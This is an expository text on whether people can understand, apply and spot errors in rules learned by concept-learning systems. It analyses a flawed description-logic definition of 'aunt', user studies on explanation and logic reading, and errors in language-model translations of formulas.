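A reader can check each branch by seeing whether it guarantees that the woman has a niece or nephew. The first and third branches do, because they require her to have a sibling who is a father or a mother, and that sibling's child is her niece or nephew. The second branch requires her husband to be a brother, which means he has a sibling, but that sibling may not have a child. Suppose Mary has no siblings and her husband Tom has one sister, who has no children. The second branch covers Mary even though she is not an aunt.

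A correct definition has to follow the relations further:

Female ⊓ (∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.⊤ ⊔ ∃married.∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.⊤).

The rule has 15 symbols, less than half of the 32 in tDL's version. The basic version of tDL can only use conditions one step away from each example, and "married to a brother" is probably the closest approximation available.

To find the mistake, a reader needs to know the notation, what the class Brother means in this knowledge base, and what an aunt is, including that an uncle's wife counts. Most people know this about aunts, but nobody has a comparable definition of a carcinogen. A toxicologist could not tell by reading DL-Learner's carcinogen rule whether its threshold of three halide structures should be four.

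The benchmark probably did not reveal the mistake because it contains nobody like Mary. Cross-validation doesn't help with this, since the held-out people come from the same families as the others. An auditor who suspects the mistake can query the records for women whom the second branch wrongly covers:

Female ⊓ ∃married.Brother ⊓ ¬∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.⊤ ⊓ ¬∃married.∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.⊤.

If this returns nobody on the closed-world reading, no test on these 202 people can expose the mistake.

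A figure caption in the same paper gives a different definition, which most naturally means that the husband must be a brother and have a child himself. This version excludes Mary if Tom is childless but includes her once they have a child. It also misses a woman who has several nephews through her childless husband. It is unclear from the paper which version got the perfect score.

### Understanding, applying and noticing

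Calling a rule "checkable" can mean that a reader can explain its conditions, apply it correctly to a new case, or notice that it is wrong. People can do one of these without the others. Someone who correctly applies the faulty definition of an aunt to Mary will conclude that she is an aunt, and will notice the mistake only by comparing this answer with what they know about aunts.

Most experiments have tested whether people can apply a rule. They start from a distinction that the AI researcher Donald Michie drew in 1988. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses in symbols what it has learned. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than people who have studied only the data.

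*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) made the last criterion measurable by defining a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people answer questions about it after studying it briefly. One sample program defines p1 as "father or mother" and p as two p1 steps in a row. It lists John as Mary's father and Mary as Harry's mother, and the question is whether p(john, harry) holds. A reader who realises that p means "grandparent" can answer at once, but a reader who only follows the steps will also get it right.

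In one experiment, comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained predicates with meaningless names, such as p1. In another, participants could not learn a relational concept from examples alone, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition learned by Metagol, an ILP system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits this work with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The result is good evidence that people can use a learned clause, but the definition was correct, so the experiment did not test how people use an incorrect one.

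### When a rule helps and when it harms

A correct rule can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a version of noughts and crosses disguised as a game of capturing territories on islands. An ILP system had learned strategies for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The two-move strategy, for example, is to create two open threats while leaving the opponent with none.

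Participants answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards, with five at each level each time. During training, everyone saw nine examples with the correct answers, and half also received explanations based on the learned rules. The researchers analysed 58 of the 90 crowdworkers, 29 in each group, after excluding those whose scores before training were very high or very low.

| Strategy | Effect of the explanations |
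|---|---|
| Win in one move | no clear difference |
| Win in two moves | better than learning from examples alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | scores fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. After a Holm correction for testing three levels, the p-value is 0.015 for harm and 0.056 for benefit, the latter just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, perhaps because many participants already played well. A trial with 13 students was too small to be conclusive.

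Ai and colleagues suggest that the three-move strategy was too long to learn. It takes seven clauses to write in full, while the participants' own descriptions suggested that crowdworkers could handle about two and students about four. People who remember only part of a strategy may play worse than people who work out each move themselves. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one long rule in one game, and the three-move positions are also harder in other ways.

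Some students also applied the three-move strategy without fully understanding it. None of the 86 descriptions of the strategy was complete and in the right order, but the students who had received explanations chose the right move in 14 of the 19 three-move positions they tried to describe.

### Predicting a system from a rule

Zhang, Röder and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to an audit in *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning*. They learned class expressions that separate the questions MST5, a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, gets right from those it gets wrong. ChatGPT translated two of these expressions into English. Computer scientists then saw 20 questions with the relevant facts and judged whether the system could answer each one.

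Forty-one people took part, and the majority was right on 16 of the 20 questions. Answers differed significantly from random guessing on 19 questions, including at least three of the four that the majority got wrong. The wrong answers on those questions suggest that people misread the explanations in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues show that people can usually apply a description-logic rule. Their experiment does not establish their conclusion that people can accurately predict the system's behaviour, because it used only questions that the rule classified correctly. A participant who followed the rule perfectly would therefore have scored 100%. Across all the questions, the two rules have F1 scores of only 0.56 and 0.57. The first rule's score is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 52% to 81%, while always predicting failure would be right 69% of the time.

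### Common errors in reading logic

Some constructors cause trouble even for people who work with them. Warren, Mulholland and colleagues (2014), in *The usability of description logics*, gave 12 computing researchers 21 questions. Each consisted of a few statements and a proposed conclusion, and participants had to judge whether the conclusion followed. They had a handout explaining the notation, which used English keywords instead of symbols. All of them answered eight of the questions correctly, but they did much worse on a few others:

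| What the question tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| not (A or B) | 11 of 12 |
| "some" | 8 of 12 |
| a relation that can have only one value | 6 of 12 |
| whether a narrower relation inherits transitivity | 4 of 12 |
| not (A and B) | 3 of 12 |

The last error could easily affect an audit, because ¬(Nitro ⊓ Chlorinated) excludes only molecules that are both, while ¬(Nitro ⊔ Chlorinated) excludes every molecule that is either. Warren and colleagues cite the psychological explanation that "not (A and B)" allows three cases (neither, only A and only B), and many people stop after thinking of the first. In an earlier study they describe, people without training in logic got 18% right on "not (A and B)" and 89% on "not (A or B)", close to the 25% and 92% that Warren and colleagues found. Accuracy rose with knowledge of logic (a rank correlation of 0.53), but some self-described experts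 also got the hardest questions wrong.

*Making Sense of Description Logics* covers negation and combinations of two quantifiers, which are common in learned definitions. In *Using insights from psychology and language to improve how people reason*, Warren, Mulholland and colleagues propose adding clearer wording to the notation for negated "and", "some" and "only". This keeps the precision of a formal language, which a free translation into English may lose.

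Explaining the logic itself has had less measurable effect. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 63 computer science students judged 24 statements after seeing an example of a conclusion that does not follow. One group saw a counterexample, another saw which missing statements would make the conclusion follow, and a third saw no explanation. Their average scores were 21.5, 20.8 and 21.2 out of 24, which did not differ significantly. The tasks were probably too easy to reveal a difference, and the sample was smaller than the planned 158.

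In another experiment, 95 online participants each studied two proofs and watched a video about the subject of one of them. The video made no significant difference to how long they took, how much of the proof they opened or how hard they found the questions. Interviews with seven people who knew some logic showed that someone could pass the multiple-choice questions by following the wording, without looking at the proof. An auditor who uses a quiz to show that staff understand a rule could run into the same problem.

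### Too long to read or too short to be useful

Demir and colleagues concede that readers may need more expert knowledge to interpret tDL's longer expressions. Other learners avoid this problem by returning very short expressions. Zhang and colleagues compared CELOE with their own learner, PruneCEL, which saves time by generating only expressions that cover at least one example. The table shows F1 scores, with expression lengths in brackets, for rules about when two question-answering systems succeed. The scores for ⊤ can be calculated from the numbers of examples.

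| System and question set | ⊤ | CELOE | PruneCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST5, QALD10 | 0.47 (1) | 0.47 (1) | 0.56 (20) |
| MST5, QALD9 on DBpedia | 0.35 (1) | 0.35 (1) | 0.57 (24) |
| MST5, QALD9 on Wikidata | 0.46 (1) | 0.50 (3) | 0.84 (28) |
| DeepPavlov, QALD9 on Wikidata | 0.37 (1) | 0.41 (3) | 0.96 (107) |

Anyone can read CELOE's one-symbol rules, but they are no better than predicting that the system always succeeds. CELOE returned such short rules because the knowledge bases are so large that it had not finished its first refinement step within the ten-minute limit. PruneCEL's longest rule has 107 symbols for only 26 successful answers, about four symbols for each, so it may well consist largely of special cases. Its scores appear to come from fitting the rule to the data, and a reader would struggle to tell which of its conditions would hold for new questions.

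The number of symbols is only a rough guide to how hard a rule is to check. A reader can judge a rule's separate alternatives one at a time, but the negated tests in tDL's branches make this harder. Muggleton and colleagues describe a study in which Lakkaraju and colleagues compared decision lists, where a rule applies only if all earlier ones have failed, with decision sets, where each rule stands alone. People who read decision sets were three times as accurate at describing a class and needed less time. This suggests that removing the unnecessary negations from the aunt definition would help readers more than the reduction in length indicates, though it would not correct the mistake about Mary.

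### Translation into English

Demir and colleagues also translate tDL's aunt rule into English, to make it accessible to people without training in logic. They use Qwen2.5, a language model that receives only the formula, and LD2NL, a program that translates by fixed rules and also uses the knowledge base. They print three sentences from the language model and one from LD2NL. In simpler words, and on the most plausible reading of each, the sentences cover the following women:

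- Model, first sentence: those who have a sibling who is a father and are also married to a brother, and those who have a sibling who is a mother and are not married to a brother.
- Model, second sentence: those who have a sibling who is a father or a mother, those married to a brother, and the mother of an individual called F5M66.
- Model, third sentence: those who have a sibling who is a father, childless women married to a brother, and childless women who have a sibling who is a mother and are not married to a brother.
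- LD2NL: those who have a sibling with a child, and those whose husband has a sibling who is a mother or a son.

Four hypothetical women show how much these differ. None of them has any siblings besides those mentioned.

| Woman | Really an aunt? | Printed formula | Model, first | Model, second | Model, third | LD2NL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single and childless, with a brother who is a father | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
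| Single with a child, and a sister who is a mother | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Childless, husband has only a childless sister | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Childless, husband has only a childless brother | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

No two translations classify all four women the same way. The model's first sentence changes an "or" to an "and", which excludes one of the most common kinds of aunt. Its second sentence gives the same results as the printed formula for all four, so it repeats the formula's two mistakes. LD2NL's sentence corrects one of these mistakes but not the other, because a man can be a son without having children.

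The translations may not come from the printed formula. The language model's translation mentions F5M66, an identifier that is not in the formula and that the model is unlikely to have invented. The rule it received probably named an individual, which would be a clear sign of overfitting that the printed formula does not show. LD2NL's sentence also seems to describe a different rule, since the printed one does not mention the husband's siblings. For an audit, the formula, score and translation must all belong to the same rule.

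Demir and colleagues find the language model's sentences arguably more fluent, and LD2NL at least ten times faster. Many readers would have to decode phrases in LD2NL's sentence such as "a female that has not as sibling has as child a person". The awkward wording at least gives them a reason to look at the formula, which the model's smooth first sentence does not.

Translation errors misled people in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. ChatGPT translated a property called "manifestation of" as "something that has a type or form", and participants then overlooked the facts that used this property. It also translated "not an agent" as "not a person", although the knowledge base uses "agent" more broadly. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but readers still can't judge a translation's accuracy by its fluency. A good translation should also help people learn. *Ultra Strong Machine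 Learning* (2025) compared people who learned a strategy on their own with people who received either concise explanations by experts or language models' explanations of learned logic programs. It concludes that the models' explanations are not yet good enough for teaching.

An auditor can test a translation on a few invented cases, as in the table above. One person applies the formula and another applies only the English sentence. If their answers differ, either the translation is wrong or someone misread what they were given. If both give the same wrong answer, as they would for Mary with the model's second sentence, the mistake is probably in the rule.

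### Noticing that a rule is wrong

None of these experiments asked people to find a mistake in a learned rule. Warren and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Eight of their 21 conclusions did not follow from the statements, and participants were significantly less accurate on these than on the valid ones (p = 0.005). They also took longer. People may first look for a reason to accept a conclusion and not always go on to look for a reason to reject it. But the eight included the two hardest questions, so the difference may come from their subject matter.

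Borgwardt and colleagues describe a study in which 18 users of Protégé, an ontology editor, repaired faulty knowledge bases. Most preferred to have explanations while they worked. The researchers had told them which conclusion was missing, so the participants did not have to discover the fault themselves.

The human evaluation of CoReX measured preferences. Finzel and colleagues asked four people with experience in ornithology or birdwatching to rank four kinds of explanation for a network that distinguishes groups of similar birds:

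- heatmaps that highlight the important parts of an image
- verbal rules
- CoReX's combination of the two
- official descriptions of the species

The raters preferred the combination to heatmaps alone or rules alone. Their agreement was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also ranked the official descriptions above heatmaps alone and rules alone, although those descriptions contain no information about the network. A high ranking may therefore mean that an explanation matches what experts know about birds. If a network relied on the background, a faithful explanation would not match that knowledge, and experts might rank it low.

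Published papers also contain mistakes that nobody pointed out. Demir and colleagues print the aunt definition without commenting on its second branch, and the LYRA study prints a property that probably leaks the answer in NCTRER. Specialists wrote both papers to demonstrate learners, not to audit rules, but a reader who uses a rule for another purpose may overlook a mistake in the same way.

A direct test would give people a mixture of correct and faulty rules about a subject they know, without saying how many are faulty. The researchers would count the faulty rules participants catch and the correct rules they reject, because someone who rejected every rule would catch all the faulty ones. One group could read formulas, another English translations, and a third only examples of each rule's answers. Some of the faulty rules should fit all the available data, as the aunt definition does,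 because testing on data would already expose the others.
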